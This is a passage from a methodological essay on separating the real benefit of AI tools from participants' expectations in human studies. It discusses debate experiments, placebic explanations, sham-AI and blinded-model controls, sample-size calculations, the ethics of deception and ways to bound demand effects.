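Carro and colleagues recruited people online to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. One pair, for example, concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Participants chose before and after reading a debate or questioning a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and consultants. The debate screen labeled the debaters only "Debater 1" and "Debater 2", with no mention of AI or of how reliable they were.

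| | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was significant (p = 0.028), but the two groups started 10 points apart. In final accuracy alone, debate had an advantage of 9 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24.

The low starting point probably accounts for some of the improvement. When more than half of a group is wrong, random changes of mind will correct more answers than they make wrong. Twenty-three people in the debate group changed their answer. If they had switched at random, about 14 would have gone from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong. The actual numbers were 19 and 4, so the debates probably helped too.

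It is harder to tell whether expectations contributed to the difference between debate and consultancy. Average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100 after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy, although accuracy did not improve after consultancy. People may have assumed that a single expert was giving an honest opinion, whereas anyone reading a debate could see that one side was wrong. But a persuasive argument with no reply could have the same effect on people who did not assume this. Effort may also have differed, because debate paid an average of £16.93 an hour and consultancy £11.48.

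Debate seems to help even people with strong opinions about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, even if they had strong prior beliefs. That experiment also compared two formats, so the same difference in trust could have contributed to its result.

### Explanations that explain nothing

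Research on explanations has come closer to a placebo test. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) took the idea from an experiment in which a researcher asked to go first at a library copying machine. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new.

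Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother with a simulated nutrition app. In the scenario, she wanted to lose weight and liked salad least, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw what the researchers call placebic ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

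| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| People who chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were so small that the difference between zero and four salads could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09 in an exact test). For the same reason, the equal numbers in the other two groups do not show that placebic explanations work as well as real ones.

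The placebic explanations also had some content. One claimed that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for their mother, so they may have been responding to this claim and not simply to being given an explanation.

Later experiments suggest that poor explanations can also reduce trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people doing an image-classification task underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw "bogus" explanations of an AI's prediction,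 which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached it. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation.

The difference may depend on how easily people can check an explanation. Users of a nutrition app cannot tell how it calculates a meal plan, but people can see when an explanation of an image points to the wrong place, and they may have their own opinion of a song. The researchers measured trust, choices or perceived accuracy, so their results do not show whether an empty explanation would make judges better or worse at catching an AI's mistakes.

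### What an empty critique would show

Eiband and colleagues recommend placebic explanations as a baseline for future studies, and the same idea would work for AI critics. One group of judges would see only an answer, a second would see it with a real critique, and a third with an empty one. The empty critique might warn that several claims in the answer could be mistaken, without saying which. Researchers would attach equivalent text to right and wrong answers, so it could not help judges tell them apart.

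If judges with the empty critique rejected more correct and incorrect answers but their d′ stayed the same, the critique would have changed only their threshold. If their d′ rose, the critique would have made them check more carefully. That would be a benefit, but a reminder might achieve it without an AI. The difference in d′ between the real and empty critiques would measure how much the real critic's comments helped judges recognise errors.

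This control matters most for studies that report only how many errors people catch. In the invented example above, judges who expected more errors caught 69% of them instead of 27%. A critic that only made judges more suspicious could produce the same increase, and readers would see the downside only if the study also reported false alarms.

An empty critique would be hard to write well. If it were vaguer than a real one, judges might notice and lose trust in the AI, as Nourani and colleagues found with weak explanations. If it were harsher, it could make judges more suspicious than the real critique does. Existing designs could still include one. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), separate groups checked facts with the help of eight selections from an AI assistant's output, so adding an empty version would need only one more group.

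### Experiments that change only the description

The most direct way to measure the effect of expectation would be a label experiment, in which judges read different descriptions of the same AI. Michael, Recchia, Carro and their colleagues did not run one. When Michael and colleagues replaced human experts with GPT-4, for example, both the arguments and the judges' beliefs about who was making them changed.

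The closest evidence comes from research on prediction software. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes large randomised experiments on how a model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy affect people's trust in it. The researchers measured trust partly by how often people changed their own prediction to match the model's. This measure shows whether stated accuracy makes people more willing to accept an AI's answers, but not whether they can recognise which answers are wrong. An oversight experiment would also have to report how many right and wrong answers people rejected at each stated accuracy.

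## Which comparison group separates the system from the belief?

Changing only the description of an AI shows what belief does, but not how much the system helps. To measure both, researchers have to decide what the comparison group gets and what it believes. In the invented briefing-note study, office workers scored 50 with neither a tool nor belief in one, 53 with belief alone, 60 with a hidden tool and 66 with both. The table shows the result each of eight designs would give for those workers.

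| Design | Averages compared | Result in points |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 16 |
| Waiting list | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), but controls expect the tool later | 16, plus or minus any effect of waiting |
| Active control with matched expectations | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 13, if the control activity does nothing |
| Sham AI | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 13 |
| Weaker model, identity hidden | Y(1,1) for one model − Y(1,1) for the other | 4, if people score 62 with the weaker model |
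| One system, randomised descriptions | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | At most 6 |
| Help without people's knowledge | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 10 |
| Full two-by-two | All four | 10 for the system, 3 for belief, 3 for their interaction |

### Controls who have no AI

Giving the control group no tool is cheap and requires no deception, but it can't separate the effect of the system from the effect of participants' beliefs about it. People in the control group may also be disappointed or secretly use AI.

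Researchers still have to decide what the control group can use, because any gain is measured relative to that. Some uplift studies allow only internet search, while others provide human experts or different software, according to Paskov and colleagues. One practitioner they interviewed pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot.

People on a waiting list get the tool after the study. That promise may soften their disappointment, but it also gives them a reason to put off solving the problem themselves. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, compared GPT-4 with both a waiting list and an hour-long chat with a supportive listener. The comparison with the listener removes the general benefit of a supportive chat, which the comparison with the waiting list includes.

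### Activities that people expect to help equally

An active control gives people something else to do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to the companion chatbot Replika every day and the other played word games such as Wordle. The activities were similar in that both groups typed words alone. But the study was about social effects, and people probably expect a companion to affect their social lives more than a word game would.

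Researchers can reduce this problem by telling participants less about the study. *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 people. The consent form mentioned an intervention and an active control but described neither task, and the researchers never told participants which group they were in. The AI that guided them through the tasks also had no information about the groups. Participants could still form an opinion of their task.

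A better check is to describe each activity to a separate sample of people and ask how much they would expect it to improve each outcome, as Boot, Simons and colleagues did with video games. Researchers can then change the control activity until the expectations match. This takes extra time and money, and a control activity that people find convincing may itself help them, in which case the comparison would understate the AI's benefit.

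### Why a sham chatbot is hard to build

A sham works best when users can't check what it does. In earlier experiments, researchers could claim that an AI was adjusting the pace of a task because participants couldn't see whether it was. A sham chatbot is harder to make convincing because users can read its answers.

If the sham tool's answers are obviously useless, people stop believing they have help, and the sham group becomes a group with no tool. If the answers are plausible but wrong, people may follow them and do worse than they would have done alone. If bad advice lowered the sham group's average in the briefing-note study from 53 to 45, for example, the real tool would appear to add 21 points instead of 13. Making the answers somewhat useful avoids this, but then the sham group is using a weak AI.

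Kosch and colleagues argue for placebo controls in research on computer systems, but accept that such controls can be inefficient, unethical or impossible, for example when people can easily identify the placebo. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving the control group a "placeholder" interface with the same layout but no working AI features. This keeps researchers from attributing the benefits of a better layout to the AI, but it does not equalise the groups' beliefs, because control participants can tell that the AI is off.

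Persuasion studies are an exception because the inactive control can be a working chatbot that discusses something else. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), one group talked to a model that tried to persuade them to sign a petition, while controls used the same interface to discuss a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), controls watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page, so comparing them with chatbot users includes any effect of simply talking to an AI.

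### Hiding which model people use

A more practical approach is to give each participant one of two real models without saying which. Both models give sensible answers, and researchers can truthfully tell everyone that they have AI help.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 1,893 people who tried to recreate a picture by writing instructions for an image generator. Some used DALL-E 2 and others used the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. Each person had 25 minutes and made at least ten attempts, with a bonus for the most successful. People who used DALL-E 3 produced closer copies.

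When the researchers then ran the instructions written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different instructions when they had the better model. They didn't know which model it was, so they must have learned from its pictures. Hiding a model's name therefore does not stop people from adapting to what it can do. It also does not keep their expectations equal for long, because people who get good results will come to expect more.

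This design estimates the gain between two models, which can be very different from the gain over working without AI. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. Access to any model raised the graded quality of their work by 0.34 standard deviations. Newer models did not lead to better work than older ones, although each year of model progress cut the time people needed by about 8%. A comparison of only two of the models could therefore have missed AI's effect on quality.

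The gain between models is still the right quantity for some decisions. If everyone can already use the older model, this gain shows what releasing the new one would add.

People may recognise a model from its speed or style, or ask it which model it is. Researchers can give both models the same interface, delay the faster one's replies and instruct both not to identify themselves.

### Changing the description or hiding the help

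When everyone uses the same system under randomly assigned descriptions, any difference between groups comes from the description. Morabito and colleagues used this design with GPT and Claude models. It is inexpensive, but it measures only the effect of belief, not the system's benefit. It also can't capture the full 6 points in the example, because people who type questions into a chatbot know they have AI help. It therefore compares high expectations with moderate ones, and even that comparison fails if people ignore the description, as many did when Kloft and colleagues warned them about a sham AI.

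The opposite approach is to help people without their knowledge, which medical researchers call hidden treatment. Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel (2011) explain in *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* that patients agree to receive a drug but do not know when they will get it. Some drugs that doctors thought relieved pain had no effect when patients received them this way.

Researchers could hide an AI in a search engine's rankings or a text editor's autocomplete. Jahani and colleagues similarly had GPT-4 rewrite a third group's instructions to DALL-E 3 without the group's knowledge. The rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%. People who had known about it might have worded their instructions differently or asked to turn it off. Hiding the help therefore removes people's control over the tool as well as their expectations. Researchers can't hide a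 chatbot this way, because people have to consult it deliberately.

### The balanced placebo design

The balanced placebo design is the full two-by-two design. Half the participants get the treatment and half get a placebo. Researchers tell half of each group that they got the treatment and the other half that they got the placebo.

Hammami and colleagues used a version of this design with the antihistamine hydroxyzine and found an interaction. Volunteers took two capsules three days apart, and the researchers described one as the drug and the other as a placebo. In one group both capsules contained the drug, and in another neither did. The volunteers rated their drowsiness over seven hours, and the researchers added up the ratings. The drug alone increased the total by 58 and belief alone by about 41, but together they increased it by 140. The main estimate of the interaction was 35, with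 a 95% interval from 6 to 65.

A third group took the drug and a placebo without knowing which was which, as in an ordinary blinded trial. The drug's apparent effect in this group was 69, higher than 58, as expected if the interaction is positive, but both estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. Expectation can also make people feel drowsy more easily than it can make them write a better report, so an interaction this large may not occur in studies of performance.

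An AI version would need both a convincing sham and a real tool that works without participants noticing it. That may be feasible for autocomplete, but not for a chatbot. Participants also have to believe what they are told. Enck and colleagues warn that sceptical people, especially medical students, may wonder why a researcher is telling them what they are getting. In Hammami's trial, 91% of those asked afterwards said they had believed the description when they took the capsule.

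Enck and colleagues propose an alternative in which everyone expects the drug on one occasion and a placebo on the other, but some get the same thing twice. For people who get the drug twice, the researchers would treat the smaller response as the drug's effect and the difference between the two responses as the effect of expectation. This method would show an expectation effect even where none exists, because two measurements of the same person usually differ. For example, if a worker's marks vary randomly from note to note with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two notes will score about 11 points higher than the worse on average.

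### Changing beliefs without lying

Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, found a way to fill a two-by-two design without telling anyone anything false. They would randomly assign people to one of two blinded trials, one with a high chance of treatment and one with a low chance, and tell them the true chance. Their model of the outcome is:

Y = α + τE_T + b(p)E_B + τb(p)E_I

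Here α is the outcome without treatment or any change in behaviour, and τ is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for the rest. The chance of treatment is p, and b(p) is how much people change their behaviour in response to p, on a scale from 0 to 1. E_T, E_B and E_I are the effects of the treatment, the behaviour and their interaction.

Suppose the two trials in the briefing-note study offer a 20% and an 80% chance of getting the tool, and belief rises in line with the chance. The averages would be:

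| | 20% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| Working tool | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The effect of belief without the tool is 52.4 − 50.6 = 1.8 points, and the interaction is (64.8 − 52.4) − (61.2 − 50.6) = 1.8 points. Both are 60% of the full 3 points because the stated chances differ by only 60 percentage points. To detect them, the researchers would need about 2.8 (1/0.6²) times as many people as they would to detect the full effects.

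Chassang and colleagues applied the idea to six existing antidepressant trials in which patients had different chances of getting the drug. With paroxetine, they found an interaction of 3.4 points on a depression scale (p < 0.03), but no effect of the drug apart from that interaction. Nobody had randomly assigned patients to the trials, so the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

Participants must not be able to tell which treatment they have, so in AI research this method suits comparisons between two similar models better than comparisons with no AI. Staff who talk to participants should not know the chance each participant was told, in case they encourage one group more.

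### How many people each design needs

For a comparison of two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.960. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, z₂ is 0.842. If d is 0.2:

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.2² ≈ 393

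An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the random error of four averages instead of two. If each cell has n people and individual scores have a variance of σ², the variance of the estimate is 4σ²/n instead of 2σ²/n. The number needed in each cell is therefore:

n = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d² ≈ 785

There are also twice as many groups, so the total is four times as large.

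| Size of effect (standard deviations) | Two groups: people per group | Total | Interaction: people per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 3,140 | 12,560 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 | 785 | 3,140 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 | 349 | 1,396 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | 126 | 504 |

The median sample in the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners was 110 people. With two groups, a study of that size can detect a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations. With four groups, it can detect an interaction only if it is at least about 1.07 standard deviations, far larger than any expectation effect on performance that the sham-AI experiments suggest.

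A two-by-two study needs fewer people if researchers want only average effects. With 197 people in each cell, or 788 in all, they could detect an average effect of 0.2 for the system and for belief, because everyone contributes to both comparisons. They would still miss most interactions smaller than 0.4.

Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI, which raises the required 393 participants to 666. If only half the participants believe a description, its average effect is half as large, so detecting it takes four times as many people.

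### A design for an uplift study

For a study of whether a new model helps people do a task, three groups are a good compromise:

| Group | What people use | What they read |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tools | Internet search and ordinary software | "You will work without an AI assistant. You can earn the same bonus as everyone else, and you can try an assistant after the study." |
| Current model | A model that is already public | "You will use an AI assistant. There is more than one version in this study, and we will tell you at the end which one you had. Its answers can be wrong." |
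| New model | The model under test | The same text as the current-model group |

Comparing the two AI groups shows what the new model adds when people start with the same expectations. Comparing the new model with the usual tools gives the total benefit, including any effect of expectation. The study gives participants no false information. To detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations, it needs 393 people in each of the three groups, or 1,179 in all.

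Researchers who also want to estimate the effect of belief could split the new-model group in two. One half would read about the model's real strengths and the other about its real weaknesses. This adds a randomised-description experiment to the uplift study without deception, because both descriptions are true.

### A design for a persuasion evaluation

A persuasion evaluation should have every group talk with an AI, and vary what the AI argues and what participants know about its purpose.

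| Group | What the chatbot does | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Discusses an unrelated topic | "You will talk to an AI chatbot about a topic that we have chosen." |
| Persuasive | Argues for a policy | The same text as the neutral group |
| Persuasive, purpose disclosed | Argues for the same policy | The same text, plus "The chatbot has instructions to change your opinion." |

The first two groups show how persuasive the chatbot is when people know it is an AI, and the third shows how much of the effect remains when they also know its goal. Asking for people's opinions before and after reduces the sample needed. If r is the correlation between the two answers in the absence of persuasion, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the required number by about 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the required number falls from 393 people per group to 142.

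A fourth group is necessary if the concern is bots that pose as humans. The simplest instruction, "You will talk to another person", would be a lie. Researchers could avoid lying by using the method of Chassang and colleagues to tell people truthfully that 80% of the partners in their group are human. But they would then need four conversations with real people for every one with the AI, so 393 AI conversations would require 1,572 human ones. This is easier with written messages, because thousands of readers can see the same few human-written texts.

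### A design for an oversight experiment

An oversight experiment could use the three groups of judges described earlier, who see answers with no critique, an empty critique or a real one. All of them would read:

"An AI answered these questions, and one in four of its answers is wrong. Some participants also see comments on the answers. The comments can be general or specific, and they can be mistaken."

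Within each group, half the judges would instead get a set of questions in which half the answers are wrong, and would read "Half of its answers are wrong." This changes how suspicious they are without deceiving them. The two sets would share some questions with identical answers, and the researchers would compare judges on those. If the real critiques help people recognise errors, they should raise d′ more than the empty critiques at both error rates.

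This design has six groups and needs about 197 judges in each, or 1,182 in all, to detect an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations between real and empty critiques. The standard deviation is that of judges' scores, so giving each judge more questions makes the scores less noisy and the same improvement easier to detect.

### Deception, consent and debriefing

Participants in an ordinary blinded trial agree not to know what they are getting, but researchers using a balanced placebo design lie to half of their participants. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, argue that this deception violates people's right to decide whether to take part based on accurate information. By this standard, hiding which of two models someone uses is much easier to justify than giving them a sham AI.

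The American Psychological Association's rules, as Miller and colleagues describe them, allow deception only if the study is valuable enough and no effective alternative is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe distress. They must also explain the deception as early as feasible, at the latest when data collection ends, and let people withdraw their data. The requirement that no effective alternative be feasible is important for AI studies because several of the designs above avoid lying altogether.

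Miller and colleagues consider these rules insufficient because people still don't know they are agreeing to be deceived. They propose "authorized deception", in which researchers tell participants in the consent form that parts of the study have been deliberately misdescribed, that an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the form accurately describes the main risks, and that they will learn the truth at the end. For the fourth group in the persuasion study, the form could read: "Some participants will receive false information about who they are talking to. We will correct it before you leave."

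Such a warning could make people suspicious and spoil the experiment. The available evidence is reassuring but weak. In one experiment that Miller and colleagues cite, 68 psychology students judged responsibility in a rape case, and a warning that they might be misinformed made no difference to their answers. But with 34 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. Psychology students may also expect deception without a warning. Enck and colleagues cite an experiment on pain relief in which authorised deception did not compromise the data either.

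Debriefing does not always reach everyone. Hammami and colleagues reached only 266 of their 473 volunteers after the study. In an online AI study, researchers can put the explanation on the final screen before payment, but people who leave early will miss it unless it is also sent to them. Missing the debriefing matters most when an AI has given false health advice or tried to change someone's political views, since people could act on what they heard long after the study.

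### Does blinding remove the behaviour that matters?

People normally know when they are using a chatbot, so critics can object that a blinded study tests a situation that never occurs. Economists had the same argument about an experiment with cowpea seeds.

*Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies* (Bulte, Beekman and colleagues, 2014) describes two trials in which Tanzanian farmers received modern or traditional seeds. In the open trial, farmers knew which type they had, and those with modern seeds harvested more. In the double-blind trial, farmers did not know, and the two types did about equally well. Farmers did much worse only when they knew their seeds were traditional. Bulte and colleagues concluded that differences in farmers' effort explained the whole benefit of modern seeds in the open trial.

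In the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*, the economist Berk Özler criticised an earlier version of the study. Özler mainly argued that no government would hand out seeds without saying what they were, so policymakers need the open trial. Özler also questioned the result because the analysis left out the many farmers who had harvested nothing from the seeds. The table shows the average harvests in kilograms before and after Özler counted those farmers' harvests as zero, assuming that each group had started with 150 households.

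| | Farmers who harvested | All farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Open trial, modern seeds | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| Open trial, traditional seeds | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Blinded trial, modern seeds | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Blinded trial, traditional seeds | 9.4 | 3.5 |

After this correction, farmers with traditional seeds did equally well whether or not they knew the seeds were traditional. The seeds themselves now appear to account for about 0.7 of the 1.1 kilograms gained in the open trial. The blinding was also imperfect, because farmers who weren't told which type they had may have assumed it was modern. Local sellers coated modern seeds in purple powder, so the researchers had coated both types.

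Özler is right that an open comparison best predicts what happens when people knowingly adopt something, but also accepts that researchers need to separate the effect of the seeds from that of the effort before applying the result to places where people hold different beliefs. Similarly, a company that measured a 16-point gain from an AI tool among enthusiastic staff could not predict the gain among sceptical staff without knowing how much the enthusiasm had contributed.

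Blinding can also hide some of a system's value. In the briefing-note study, people can gain the 3 points of interaction only with the tool, so Chassang and colleagues would count them as part of its benefit, but a study with hidden help would miss them. This is a good reason to keep an open comparison with people's usual tools in an uplift study, even when the comparison between models is blinded.

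## How can a study measure and bound expectations it cannot remove?

Even when participants know they have an AI, researchers can keep graders and analysts from knowing who had it. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered this only a partial remedy. Researchers can instead keep the groups' expectations as similar as possible, measure any difference between them, and calculate how much of the result that difference could explain.

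### Instructions and expectation questions

Neutral instructions name the tool, explain how to use it and say that it can make mistakes. They don't call it powerful or experimental, or mention how well earlier users did. Written instructions are safer than a live introduction, in which staff can pass on their own enthusiasm. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a researcher who is keen on AI and introduces the study more thoroughly to the AI group than to the control group.

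Neutral wording does not guarantee neutral expectations. Many participants in Kloft and colleagues' experiments expected an AI to help them even after reading that it harmed performance. Researchers therefore have to ask participants what they expect. They should ask every group, because high expectations in the AI group are hard to interpret without knowing what the control group expected. They should also ask about each outcome separately, since someone may expect an AI to speed up their work but not improve it.

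Kloft and colleagues asked about expectations before the task in three formats, and repeated the questions in the past tense afterwards:

- how strongly people agreed, from 1 to 7, that they would perform better with the AI than without it
- whether they would be slower or faster with the AI, on a slider from 0 to 100
- how many answers out of 200 they expected to get right with the AI, and how many without it

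The last format is the most useful because the forecasts are in the same units as the results. In the briefing-note study, all the workers could answer questions like these after learning which group they were in:

- "What mark out of 100 do you expect your note to get?"
- "How many minutes do you expect to spend on it?"
- "What mark would you expect if you were in the other group?"

Therapy researchers often use the credibility and expectancy questionnaire, which Grant Devilly and Thomas Borkovec published in 2000. Three of its six questions measure credibility, for example by asking how logical the therapy seems and whether the patient would recommend it to a friend. The other three measure expectancy, including how much improvement the patient thinks will occur, from 0% to 100%. The distinction is useful for AI too, because a person can find a tool's design sensible and still doubt that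 it will help them. But a control group with no tool cannot rate how logical its treatment seems, so an uplift study also needs questions that all participants can answer, such as what mark they expect to get.

Asking about expectations could also create them. Participants who had not considered whether the tool would help must now make a forecast, and they may work harder to meet it. The questions may also reveal what the researchers are studying. Researchers can check for these effects by asking only a random half of each group and seeing whether the measured gain differs between people who were asked and people who were not. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed this kind of design in 1949 to test whether a pretest changes a study's result. Asking a separate sample, as Boot and colleagues did, avoids influencing the participants but doesn't measure what they expected.

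### Grading without knowing who used AI

Kelly and colleagues recommend that graders have no other role in the study, and that researchers shuffle the work and remove metadata before grading. A grader may still recognise AI-assisted writing from its layout, its stock phrases or a chatbot's closing remark that the writer forgot to delete.

Researchers can remove some of these clues by converting every note to the same font and plain layout and deleting leftover remarks from the chatbot. They should write the rules for these edits in advance, apply them to both groups, and have the edits made by someone who doesn't know which group each note came from. They should not rewrite the prose, since that could remove part of what the tool contributed. Removing headings could have the same effect if they make a briefing note easier to use. Where layout is part of the quality, researchers can have different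 graders mark the original and the plain version.

Suppose graders deduct 4 points from any note they think an AI helped to write, roughly the penalty that Reis and colleagues found for medical advice. If graders suspect 60% of the notes written with the tool and 10% of those written without it, they will understate the tool's benefit by (0.6 − 0.1) × 4 = 2 points. To measure the penalty directly, researchers could show several graders the same notes and randomly choose which ones to label as AI-assisted for each grader.

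Objective outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, avoid the need for graders altogether.

### Records of time and effort

Kelly and colleagues recommend logging when participants start and finish, how long they are idle, how often they query the AI and how many times they revise their work. If workers with the tool spend 50 minutes on a note and those without it spend 40, extra effort may explain part of the gain. The log cannot show whether they spent longer because they believed in the tool, enjoyed using it or had more suggestions to read.

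Kelly and colleagues also suggest reporting results with and without an adjustment for time. The adjusted result is hard to interpret because the tool affects how long people work. If the tool helps people write better notes by giving them more ideas to develop, adjusting for time removes part of its real benefit. It is better to decide before the study whether to measure how well people do in a fixed time or how well they do when they can choose when to stop.

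### Checking what participants believed

Manipulation checks often show that people missed what researchers told them. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) describes a survey in which explicitly stating the hypothesis raised the share of people who could later pick it from a list by only 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another. Across all the paper's surveys, 33% of people picked the right hypothesis without any help.

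Researchers should ask these questions after measuring the main outcome but before revealing any deception, because people who have just learned that a tool was fake may be embarrassed to admit they believed in it.

When a study hides which of two models people have, researchers can ask them to guess and then calculate an index that the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. For each group:

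blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone in the group

Suppose 100 people use a new model. If 70 guess correctly, 20 guess wrongly and 10 are unsure, the index is (70 − 20) / 100 = 0.50, with a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.66. An index of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, 0 means equal numbers guessed correctly and wrongly, and −1 means everyone guessed wrongly.

Researchers need the index for both groups to tell whether the groups' beliefs differ. If 70 of 100 people with the old model also think they have the new one and 20 think they have the old one, that group's index is −0.50. Both groups then hold the same beliefs, even though most people with the new model guessed correctly. If instead 70 people with the old model guess correctly and 20 guess wrong, that group's index is also 0.50. In that case, 70% of the new-model group believe they have the new model,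 compared with only 20% of the old-model group.

Even then, the new model's benefit may have caused the difference in beliefs, rather than the other way round. For example, people might judge only by how well the task went, with everyone who does well guessing "new" and everyone else guessing "old". If 70% of people do well with the new model and 40% with the old one, the indices are 0.40 and 0.20, although nobody recognised either model. The 2010 revision of the CONSORT reporting guideline dropped its request for researchers to report how well blinding had worked, partly because of doubts about what such guesses mean.

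Asking people after a few minutes to guess which model they are using, and to explain their guess, makes the answers more informative. "It looks like the one I use at home" suggests that the disguise failed, whereas "it got everything right" suggests that the person is judging by results. These two explanations are hard to separate if the better model's first reply is noticeably better.

### Bounding demand effects

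People may also respond to what they think the researchers want. In a comparison of two groups:

measured gain = true gain + demand effect in the tool group − demand effect in the control group

Demand effects cancel out if they are equal in both groups, but not if workers with the tool try to make it look good while workers without it try to make its absence look bad.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed creating demand effects on purpose in order to limit how large the hidden ones could be. The method works as follows:

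1. Randomly divide both the tool group and the control group in half.
2. Tell one half of each group that the researchers expect higher scores than people would normally get, and the other half that they expect lower scores.
3. For the lower bound, subtract the average of the controls told "higher" from the average of the tool users told "lower".
4. For the upper bound, subtract the average of the controls told "lower" from the average of the tool users told "higher".

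Suppose tool users in the briefing-note study average 67 when told "higher" and 65 when told "lower", and controls average 51 and 49.5. The gain is between 65 − 51 = 14 points and 67 − 49.5 = 17.5 points.

The method assumes that people on average go along with the researchers' wishes, and that the statements are stronger than any hints already in the study. To test the first assumption, de Quidt and colleagues had people do a task twice and asked them the second time to do either more or less. About 65% changed their behaviour in the requested direction, 30% did not change it and 5% did the opposite. Researchers cannot test the second assumption directly, because they never observe how people would behave without any hints.

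Researchers applied the method to 11 standard economics tasks, such as sharing and investing money, in online experiments with about 19,000 people. In the weak version, they told one group that they expected people who read these instructions to do more than they normally would, and told another group that they expected less. Both statements were true because each referred only to the people who read it. In the strong version, they told participants "You will do us a favor" if you do more, or less, than normal.

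| | Weak statement | Strong statement |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between people told "more" and "less" | 0.13 standard deviations | 0.6 |
| Range across tasks | About 0 to 0.29 | 0.23 to 1.06 |
| Bounds on how much pay increased effort | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.23 to 1.21 |

The bottom row comes from a task in which people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, with or without pay for each point. Pay increased effort even under the widest bounds. The narrow bounds for the weak statement make the result look slightly better than it should, because unpaid people told "less" did a little more than those told "more". The researchers treated this as chance and used the average of the two.

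Mummolo and Peterson also found little sign of demand effects in five surveys with more than 12,000 people. They repeated well-known political experiments, and telling some participants the hypothesis did not detectably change the results. They then offered some people $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk, this raised one effect by 14 percentage points and another by 5, but it made no detectable difference in two samples from a survey company. The workers could evidently give answers that supported the hypothesis, but they didn't do so unless they were paid.

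In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to produce false results by pushing the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions. They could not eliminate or reverse any of four classic findings, in a laboratory or on two online platforms. In a later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough and that bounding works well when doubts remain.

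This evidence is most reassuring for AI studies that resemble these experiments, such as a short online test of persuasion. It is less reassuring when participants see the same staff for weeks or test a product their own company makes. Those participants may care much more about what the researchers want, so the strong statement would be a safer choice.

Demand bounds are also meant to capture only the effect of participants trying to please the researcher, not other expectation effects, such as workers persisting because they trust the tool or control participants becoming discouraged. Telling participants that the researcher expects low scores may lower their confidence as well as reveal what the researcher wants. If so, the bounds include an unknown share of those other effects.

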